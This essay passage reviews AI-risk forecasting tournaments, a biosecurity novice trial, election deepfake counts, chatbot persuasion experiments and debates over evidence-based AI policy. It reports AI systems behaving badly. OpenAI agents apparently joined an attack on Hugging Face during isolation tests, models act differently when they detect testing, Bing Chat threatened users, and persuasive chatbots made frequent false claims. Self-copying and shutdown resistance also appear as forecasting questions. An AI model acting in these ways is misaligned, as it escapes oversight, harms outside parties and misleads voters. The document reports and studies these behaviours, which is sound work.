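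The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Their accuracy so far therefore doesn't show which group to believe.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group, chosen because its members disagreed strongly. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks discussing AI with eleven experts who were worried about it. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding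 was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. If no group had found this by 2030, the worried participants would be reassured, because several more years of progress would have passed without such abilities appearing. The Forecasting Research Institute expects the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair.

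Most of the other useful questions were useful to only one group. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term effects on the economy. The participants couldn't simply add up the expected effects of the answers, because the questions overlap. For example, if AI seeks power, it can probably do many other things too.

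Strong evidence can widen the gap in percentage points between two groups' estimates. Suppose both groups learn something that they agree is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The worried group's estimate rises from 20% to 71%, while the sceptics' rises from 0.12% to 1.2%. Both groups multiplied their odds by ten, but the sceptics started with odds about 200 times lower.

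In August 2026, METR reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests that were meant to keep the agents apart. The sceptics said they would take this kind of real-world behaviour seriously, although it isn't the same as an AI copying itself or resisting shutdown. How much they should change their estimate depends on how much more likely such an incident is if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't. If it is three times as likely, they should go from 0.12% to about 0.36%.

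Tripling their estimate is a large change in belief for the sceptics, but it doesn't change whether they should support the $10 billion programme, because their original estimate was already well above its present-people threshold. Both groups should support the programme if they accept its cost and its effect on the risk. They would disagree about the $1 trillion plan, which the sceptics would still reject at their higher estimate.

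Much of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives. In 2023, both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also shows close agreement about arrival among the institute's 2026 panel, though people can agree about timing and still disagree about the danger. If artificial general intelligence comes before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

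### Whether anyone can check the forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a good way to justify forecasts of existential risk from AI. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would darken the sky. AI risk has no comparable record and no reliable theory to calculate from. A forecaster's success at predicting elections is weak evidence that they can predict human extinction.

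A track record also gives little protection against exaggerated estimates of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always gives the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. They ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that the first gets the better score.

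Let ε be the lowest probability the second forecaster will give, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of questions. On the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the first forecaster's average advantage is about ε on those questions and about ε² over all questions. Luck makes the average score over N forecasts vary by about √(0.1/N), so N must be around 1/ε⁴, or 100 million, to distinguish the advantage from luck. On the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the advantage over all questions is about ε³, so N must be around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

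Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough on the logarithmic score, or only about a thousand if every question were about an event with a probability below 1%. Researchers could therefore find out whether someone exaggerates small risks in general. The more serious problem is that there aren't a thousand rare events that resemble extinction from AI, so researchers still couldn't find out whether the person exaggerates that particular risk.

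Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the forecasts are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and forecasters who are unsure have a reason to round up, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that forecasters may ignore this incentive when nobody will score them for decades, and that there are also reasons why people might underestimate the risk. They leave those reasons out because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI, but that view about legitimate policy isn't evidence about the size of the risk.

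One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions on AI would raise it. The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but added that they should also do some good if it is high. This criticism is fair, because an unreliable estimate of 3% isn't evidence that the true figure is 0.01%, and a government that discards the estimate still has to act as though the risk were high or low.

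Other defenders of forecasting say that probability estimates are most useful when people state in advance what would change them. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million and someone who puts it at 10% might both say how much they would revise their estimates if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down a country's power grid. If the attack happened, or if years passed without one, observers could at least check whether each person had responded as they said they would.

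### A trial with laboratory novices

Researchers can test some of the steps that might lead to a catastrophe. One worry is that AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a set of laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the full set, compared with 6.6% of those without it. These percentages match 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76.

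Only nine people finished, so this result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. It is roughly three times as likely if AI makes no difference as it is if AI doubles the chance of finishing. Hong and colleagues also estimated, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. No effect and a doubling fit that estimate about equally well, and each fits it nine or ten times better than a tripling. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from the models it tested, but it doesn't show whether they provide a moderate benefit or none.

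The trial provides much less evidence about existential risk. A novice who completes every task is still a long way from causing a pandemic, and most pandemics would not end humanity. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics also includes the risk from governments and trained scientists, which the trial did not study. Suppose novices with AI account for a tenth of the total risk, and the trial justifies halving their share. The total then falls from about 3.3% to about 3.2%.

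The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are more capable. Its result would be almost equally likely whether or not models released two years later could guide a novice through every step, so the likelihood ratio for claims about those later models is close to 1. The trial was more useful to a company deciding in 2025 how strictly to block questions about biology. It also gives later researchers a baseline. So few novices finished without AI that if a third of novices finished with a newer model, even a trial of this size would be strong evidence that AI had started to make a difference.

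## Election misinformation as the contrasting case

Elections let researchers compare what people feared from AI with what happened, a kind of evidence that existential risks do not provide. According to *Don't Panic Yet*, an assessment by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, nearly half of the world's people had the chance to vote in 2023 or 2024, so researchers could soon make this comparison. It helps test the sixth premise of the argument from large stakes, that the break-even probability of a measure against election misinformation lies inside the range of estimates that experts dispute. If it does, an ordinary finding could show whether the measure is worth its cost.

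### What people feared

In October 2023, Nancy Gibbs, who directs Harvard's Shorenstein Center, predicted that people would remember 2024 as the first AI election, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI and Democracy* (2023). Three months later, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change how people vote, Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reported. Simon and Altay cite a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

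None of these warnings came with a probability. The computer scientist Hany Farid wrote in August 2024 that AI misinformation would "definitely" affect that year's US election, but that nobody knew by how much (Farid and McIsaac (2024), *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*, which presents opposing views). An effect of unknown size is almost impossible to disprove and can't be compared with a break-even probability. The sixth premise therefore relies on a range of estimates that experts had mostly not given.

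Researchers disagreed, though, about whether AI would cause a flood of effective misinformation. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also criticise forecasts of existential risk, had predicted that it would not. They argued that writing a false story was already easy, and that the hard part was getting people to see it, which AI does not make easier. Simon and Altay had also been sceptical since 2023.

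### What researchers counted

Kapoor and Narayanan later tested their prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They judged whether each case was intended to deceive voters and, if so, estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI.

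They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate in California had lost his voice to laryngitis and openly used a clone of it to meet voters. Journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Another four cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception. An editor or voice actor could have produced any of the deceptive items for a few hundred dollars at most.

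The best-known American case was a phone call to as many as 20,000 voters, in which a fake version of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The man who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. An impersonator could have recorded the same message. The Federal Communications Commission fined the person responsible for the call $6 million under rules that apply to such calls whether or not they use AI.

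These fakes could have been made cheaply without AI, so they didn't need it. AI could still increase the number of fakes, because more people might try something that costs $1 than something that costs $300. But the number was small. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the database may have missed many cases, though a separate list by the German Marshall Fund, started in September 2023, had only 133 entries. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, used another database and also found that deceptive deepfakes were only a fraction of the political deepfakes in circulation, even during elections.

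Other organisations counted AI content in different ways. The table gives the figures that Simon and Altay collected.

| Place | What people examined | AI content found |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | fewer than 24, or about 1% |
| United Kingdom | Viral AI disinformation and deepfakes in the general election | 16 cases |
| European Union and France | The same, in two sets of elections | 11 cases |
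| Bangladesh | Content that professionals fact-checked | 1.9% |
| United States | Election misinformation listed by the News Literacy Project | about 6% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers reviewed | under 1% |
| Logically Facts, a fact-checking group | Its own 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |

These figures could be too low, because fact-checkers may miss good fakes. Suppose they caught every ordinary falsehood but missed nine out of ten AI fakes. A reported AI share of 1% would then mean a true share of about 9%, which is still a small minority.

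A bigger problem is that counting fakes doesn't measure their effect on votes. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording spread in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud. A database would count it as one entry, whether or not it changed the result. The pro-Russian candidate won. Researchers who studied the case put more weight on distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia than on the recording, but nobody can rerun the election without it to check.

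The best reason to doubt that such fakes change many votes is older research on campaigns. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections, along with nine new experiments by the same political scientists. The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero in both sets. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, and the effects on turnout were small. If well-funded professional campaigns change so few minds, an anonymous fake will probably change fewer.

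Official bodies and research institutes mostly agreed. US intelligence agencies said in September 2024 that AI was speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. The Alan Turing Institute counted the British and European cases and found no evidence that they meaningfully affected any of those election results. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtle ones.

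Some experts changed their minds. One working group reported that by its last meeting, every participant admitted they had expected AI to play a bigger role in the 2024 elections. They could check their expectations against an outcome, unlike the forecasters in the existential-risk tournament, who mostly kept their views.

### Chatbots that argue with voters

The 2024 evidence is mainly about recordings, pictures and posts, but a chatbot can answer a voter's objections one by one. Two large studies of this, published in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025, both found bigger effects than those of ordinary advertising.

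In the *Nature* study *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) summarise the results in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and about a third of that remained a month later. By comparison, political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, on a realistic estimate. The chatbots had the most effect on people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects were above 10 points.

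The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), was about policies instead of candidates. It recruited 76,977 British adults to talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, raising the average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

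Tailoring arguments to each voter, which many people had worried AI would do, made little difference in this study. Giving the model personal information added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The most persuasive models were often the least accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot designed to be as persuasive as possible would shift people's views by about 16 points, and that about 30% of its factual claims would be wrong, compared with 16% in an average conversation. But the false claims may not be why these models persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate without becoming significantly more persuasive. Chatbots seem to persuade people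 by making many claims, and they make more mistakes when they make more claims.

In a June 2026 preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled people. They paid several groups to argue for policies in text conversations with strangers, and offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best persuaders in most groups. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved them.

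| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. AI lost its advantage over them only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Without that limit, it wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. People were also bad at noticing false claims, as whether they thought a persuader had lied had almost no correlation with the share of that persuader's claims that were wrong.

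AI also raised more money than canvassers from a fundraising firm. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to AI gave 21 pence more on average than the comparison group, while those who talked to the canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

### From an experiment to a result

None of these studies showed that AI had changed the result of an election. Most of them measured opinions just after a conversation, and the effects fade. In the 2026 preprint, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later. By then, the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

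A conversation also has to happen before it can persuade anyone. As a rough guide, the average shift across all voters is

share of voters reached × effect of a conversation × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose that 5% of voters talk to a chatbot that favours one candidate, that each conversation moves them by 2.5 points, and that a third of the effect lasts until they vote. The average shift is then 0.05 × 2.5 × 1/3, or about 0.04 points. If each point on the scale were worth a percentage point of the vote, which is a large assumption, the candidate would gain 4 votes in every 10,000. That could decide only an extremely close race. If the chatbot reached half of all voters, the candidate would gain 0.4 percentage points and the rival would lose as much, enough to decide many more races. If the rival had an equally persuasive chatbot with the same reach, most of the effect would cancel.

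Several things could keep the effect small outside an experiment. People in these studies had agreed to take part, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that those in the *Nature* study knew the AI would try to persuade them. The conversations in the first study of the 2026 preprint lasted about 14 minutes, and few voters would choose to argue about policy with an AI for that long. People may also trust an AI less if they think it is politically biased, as *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports from an experiment on economic misconceptions.

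Chatbot use is the factor most likely to have changed since 2024. A survey cited by Simon and Altay found that only 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that by August 2026, millions of people were using chatbots to look up or create information about elections. So although the low counts from 2024 are good evidence about deepfakes in that year, they are weak evidence about chatbots in later elections.

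The US midterm elections in November 2026 will provide new evidence, but perhaps not about the effects that matter most. A simple randomised trial needs about 39,000 voters in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of one percentage point in the vote, and about 4 million in each to have the same chance of detecting a shift of a tenth of a point. Researchers can reduce these numbers by using data on how people voted before, but an effect too small to detect could still decide a close election. Studying many elections helps researchers learn much more about large effects than about small ones.

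### Two deepfake laws

In two American states, laws on election deepfakes mostly did not follow the evidence, which counts against the idea that findings about near-term harms settle policy.

In September 2024, California passed a law against deceptive AI content about elections, two months before the election that would provide the first good evidence of its effects. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Harris campaign video using an imitation of her voice, sued at once. In October, a federal judge blocked most of the law because it probably violated the First Amendment. In August 2025, the judge struck it down. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. These rulings did not depend on how many votes deepfakes change.

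Minnesota banned some election deepfakes in 2023. When Kohls and a state legislator challenged the law, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation wrote a statement for the state about the dangers of deepfakes. He used a chatbot to help write it, and the statement cited articles that did not exist. In January 2025, the judge refused to consider it. She also refused to block the law, but for reasons that did not involve research on deepfakes. She found that the law did not cover Kohls's parodies and that the legislator had waited too long to ask.

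In California and Minnesota, lawyers had more influence than researchers, although people who contrast elections with existential risk often suggest that a study of election misinformation will settle the matter. The evidence could still help a legislature drafting a new law in 2026.

### How far the contrast holds

The contrast depends partly on the harm that restrictions can do. Limits on AI content can suppress useful or harmless speech, and half of the cases in the WIRED database were not deceptive. A broad ban could have stopped the Venezuelan journalists and the candidate with laryngitis as well as the people who faked Biden's voice. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that further limits on AI-generated speech might breach the First Amendment and would probably do little to reduce the threat. A deepfake law has a higher break-even probability if the legislature counts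 lost speech as well as spending.

The harm from election misinformation is also usually limited. A government that wins with the help of a lie normally has to face the voters again within a few years, while extinction is irreversible. So a legislature can reasonably wait for better evidence about deepfakes, and can repeal a law that turns out to be unnecessary. The findings from 2024 are a good reason to reject a broad and costly ban, as the sixth premise suggests.

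A rule that only requires campaigns to label fake recordings is inexpensive and restricts little speech, so it could be worthwhile even if the risk were well below 1%. As the robocall case shows, an existing rule against deception can also cover AI at almost no extra cost.

Findings about how well laws work may matter more here than findings about the level of risk. The election law in the earlier example removed a tenth of the risk and had a break-even probability of 10%. If it removed only a fiftieth, the break-even probability would be 50%. The persuasion experiments give two reasons to expect such laws to remove little of the risk. First, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a helper model to pick the most persuasive of several replies, which made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Rules for the largest AI companies would not stop someone from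 doing that at home. Second, if chatbots persuade mainly by making a large number of claims, a ban on false ones might prevent few votes from being changed.

The strongest objection to the contrast is that a damaged election could also increase existential risk. Governments negotiate arms control, fund pandemic defences and regulate AI, and they may do these badly if voters don't trust them or if the wrong people win. Suppose misinformation that swings an election raises the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. At $1 million a life, that adds $80 billion to the loss on the present-people view, more than the $50 billion the legislature in the example was worried about. The law's break-even probability falls from 10% to about 4%. On the total view, with 10 quadrillion future lives, it falls to about 1 in 20 million. Hardly any finding about misinformation could then count against the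 law, so the election case would no longer differ from the existential one.

But the figure of 1 in 100,000 needs a defence, like the small probabilities that Thorstad criticises. It also has to be the *net* effect. A swung election might bring in a government that handles nuclear weapons or AI better than its rival would have, and if a better government is as likely as a worse one, the effects of changing the winner cancel out. The damage to trust in elections would remain, since it does harm whoever wins. Simon and Altay warn that exaggerated talk about AI and elections could also reduce that trust, so a campaign against misinformation may cause some of the damage it is meant to prevent.

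Someone who thinks both problems matter might also worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms like election misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments, 10,800 participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more. The experiments are weaker evidence about competition for political time and money, because a parliament can't debate two bills at once as easily as a person can worry about two problems.

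## How governments and companies can justify acting on uncertain risks

A person who believes that AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction can donate to safety research or change careers, and the burden falls mostly on that person. A government that acts on the same estimate places burdens on other people, including some who think the estimate is far too high. A government may therefore need a better-supported estimate to justify a law than a donor needs to decide where to give.

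### Reasons that citizens can reject

Political philosophers call the requirement that a state give people reasons they could reasonably accept when it restricts them public justification. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this requirement to AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a state should not limit anyone's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Policymakers who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, which they can't do if the forecaster was guessing. The explanation matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall mostly on a few people. For example, a limit on open releases, which let anyone download and run an AI model, would make companies and researchers give up something useful because of a danger they may reasonably doubt.

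Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions. They also think governments can use forecasts of more measurable things, such as AI's effects on the economy, to prepare for disruption. But they doubt that an estimate of existential risk is much use to officials. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her view techno-optimistic because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call a view techno-optimistic only if the figure were about a thousand times lower, roughly 0.015%. Even then, the $10 billion safety programme would just be worth its cost on the present-people view.

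Narayanan and Kapoor's principle is a stronger objection to bans than to spending. Governments often spend taxes on things that some reasonable people oppose, and few people think this makes the spending illegitimate. Leaving a technology unrestricted can also impose a risk on people who reasonably believe it is dangerous. They treat freedom to develop AI as the default, but when AI could harm third parties, that default also has to be justified.

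Their alternative is to choose policies that do some good on balance even if the existential risk is negligible. The break-even formula shows how demanding this is. Let B be the benefit that a measure brings whether or not the danger is real, such as more reliable software. The measure is worth its cost when fpV + B > C, so

p* = (C − B)/(fV)

If a measure's ordinary benefits (B) are at least as large as its cost (C), it can be justified without forecasting the risk. The $10 billion programme would fail this test if it brought $6 billion of ordinary benefits, even though it would be worth its cost on the present-people view at any risk above 1 in 20,000.

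As one of their readers pointed out, policies also need to be justifiable if the risk is high. Suppose a safety standard costs $1 billion, brings $2 billion of ordinary benefits and removes 0.01% of the risk. The table uses the present-people view to compare the standard with the original programme, which has no ordinary benefits.

| Measure | Net benefit if the risk is negligible | Net benefit if the risk is 1% |
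|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| Safety programme | −$10 billion | $790 billion |

A government that adopts only the standard saves $10 billion in the first case but gives up $790 billion in the second. It should fund the programme as well, unless it thinks there is less than a 1 in 80 chance that the 1% figure is right.

Müller and Spielkamp reject this kind of calculation altogether in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch. They accept that future people matter, but argue that adding up benefits across future generations gives false precision and lets remote possibilities outweigh the human rights of people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis has a similar problem because it cannot recognise principles such as human dignity. On a rights-based approach, benefits to some people can't simply outweigh violations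 of other people's basic rights.

This objection limits what a government may do about a risk, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. Developing prototype vaccines violates nobody's rights, so that decision still depends on cost and probability. Secretly monitoring everyone's computers might be wrong at any plausible level of risk. If so, new estimates of the risk wouldn't change that verdict either, but the reason would be a moral limit on the measure rather than the size of the stakes.

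### What voters will accept

Shulman and Thornley describe what a government might do if it thought the loss of future generations was overwhelmingly bad. It might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents stay permanently cut off. To fund this, it might raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that a democratic government could not adopt it and keep it in place.

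Shulman and Thornley propose that longtermists campaign instead for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which by their estimates already justifies far more spending on prevention. This would extend an existing practice, since US agencies have had to analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations since the Reagan administration. Shulman and Thornley expect this approach to lower existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy would, partly because many of the best measures against existential risk, such as AI safety research, are also cheap ways to save the lives of people alive today.

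Another reason is that one precaution can reduce the benefit of another. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk of catastrophe is then 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and an early-warning network would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point. Further spending may therefore achieve much less after a government has funded everything that passes a cost-benefit test.

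This may not satisfy someone who holds the total view. If 10 quadrillion future lives are at stake, a remaining difference of 0.01 percentage points is worth a trillion lives. That person could agree that the two policies lower the risk by almost the same amount and still care a great deal about the difference.

Some precautions, such as refuges to help a few survivors rebuild civilisation, do little for people alive now. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges according to what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. The US Department of Justice set a precedent in its analysis of disability rules, which considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more. In one survey,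 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

Critics find the proposal too conservative. Most voters would not accept closing factory farms today, but there is nothing wrong with campaigning for it. Elected leaders have also acted ahead of public opinion, as with the abolition of slavery, and people now admire some of them for it. Shulman and Thornley can reply that they object to governments imposing heavy burdens against voters' wishes, not to citizens trying to change those wishes. But they also want longtermists to commit, even in private, to never pressing governments for more than cost-benefit analysis and citizens' altruism would justify. Few abolitionists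 would have accepted such a limit. Shulman and Thornley defend the limit partly as a way to earn trust, because voters who suspect that longtermists would go further once in power may exclude them altogether.

Cost-benefit analysis also gives smaller countries less reason to act alone. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and its government values each life less, at about £2 million. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, their $400 billion package is worth $646 billion to Americans but would be worth less than $65 billion to Britain. Countries could share the cost, but such agreements are hard to reach.

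### Acting early or waiting for evidence

A government that accepts cost-benefit analysis still has to decide how much evidence to wait for. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems improve quickly, but researchers need time to learn their effects. Governments that act too early may entrench useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm. The dilemma is worst for the newest risks, where researchers still rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which does not recommend specific policies.

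Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, including Narayanan, put more weight on the danger of acting too early. In a 2024 essay, they wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". All 17 and three more co-authors published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science* in 2025. The paper argues that evidence should inform policy and that policy should also help produce evidence faster.

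A few months before the *Science* paper, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticised the essay in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but warn that governments can make it harder to get by demanding too much of it before they act. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers do, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce evidence.

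They list 15 goals for such rules. The rules could require developers to register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, let independent experts do the same and report serious incidents. The law could also protect whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had achieved nine of the 15 goals by February 2025, and Britain and the United States had achieved one each.

Casper and colleagues also think the existing evidence is biased. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If every launch had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, nine successes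 in a row would still happen 39% of the time.

Casper and colleagues point out that opponents of tobacco and climate regulation also used demands for more evidence to delay action. They add that five of the essay's 17 authors had business ties that it did not disclose. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. People who ask for more evidence are sometimes right to wait, as sceptics about election deepfakes were in 2024.

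The two sides are closer than the criticism suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors asked for strong evidence before highly committal policies, and most of the 15 goals involve little commitment. They also called for a registry and incident reporting but did not say what role regulators should play. Casper and colleagues want governments to be able to compel companies to provide the information, and they describe the burden of registration as a little unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for registration but less so for independent risk assessments, which take time and require access to a company's systems.

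There is wide support for collecting evidence now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises where AI researchers around the world agree, says that policymakers can greatly help research by setting up ways for leading developers to report evidence. According to Bengio and colleagues, China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce such measures.

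### Rules set in advance

Reports are useful only if someone would act on them. An if-then commitment states in advance which finding will trigger which measure. For example, a company might promise not to release a model without extra security if tests show that it can carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage such risks. Bengio and colleagues note that these documents differ in the risks they cover, where they set the thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one.

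People who disagree about the risk can still agree on a rule that takes effect only if tests find evidence of danger. Suppose a government will require a $10 billion safeguard only if testers find that an AI system can copy itself and resist being shut down. A sceptic who gives that finding a 2% chance expects the rule to cost $200 million on average, and can accept it because they think the government will probably never have to use it. Someone who gives the finding a 40% chance expects a cost of $4 billion, but thinks the protection is worth it. If the government does require the safeguard, it can justify the decision to the public more easily with a test result that other people can check than with a forecast of extinction.

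The rule also has to cover inconclusive tests. If it requires action only when tests show a danger, a company with poor tests can carry on as before. If it requires action unless tests rule the danger out, the company has to take precautions until its tests improve, which gives it a reason to pay for better ones but also leads to more false alarms.

Several companies took the more cautious approach in 2025, adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The trial with laboratory novices would not have ruled this out either, because it was too small to exclude a moderate benefit.

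Ruling out a danger is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, and may then behave differently. Experts who search a model for dangerous behaviour can also miss it. If no realistic test could satisfy a rule, the rule becomes a permanent restriction that further research can't change. A good rule therefore specifies what evidence would be enough to lift the restriction.

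### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI acted on a risk it had not proven. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, has a level for cyberattacks called Critical. On 7 August, the company said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

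On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was its first at the Critical level. Only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later, the company began a wider release of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

The Critical level may not have caused all of the delay that summer. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of the training for its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

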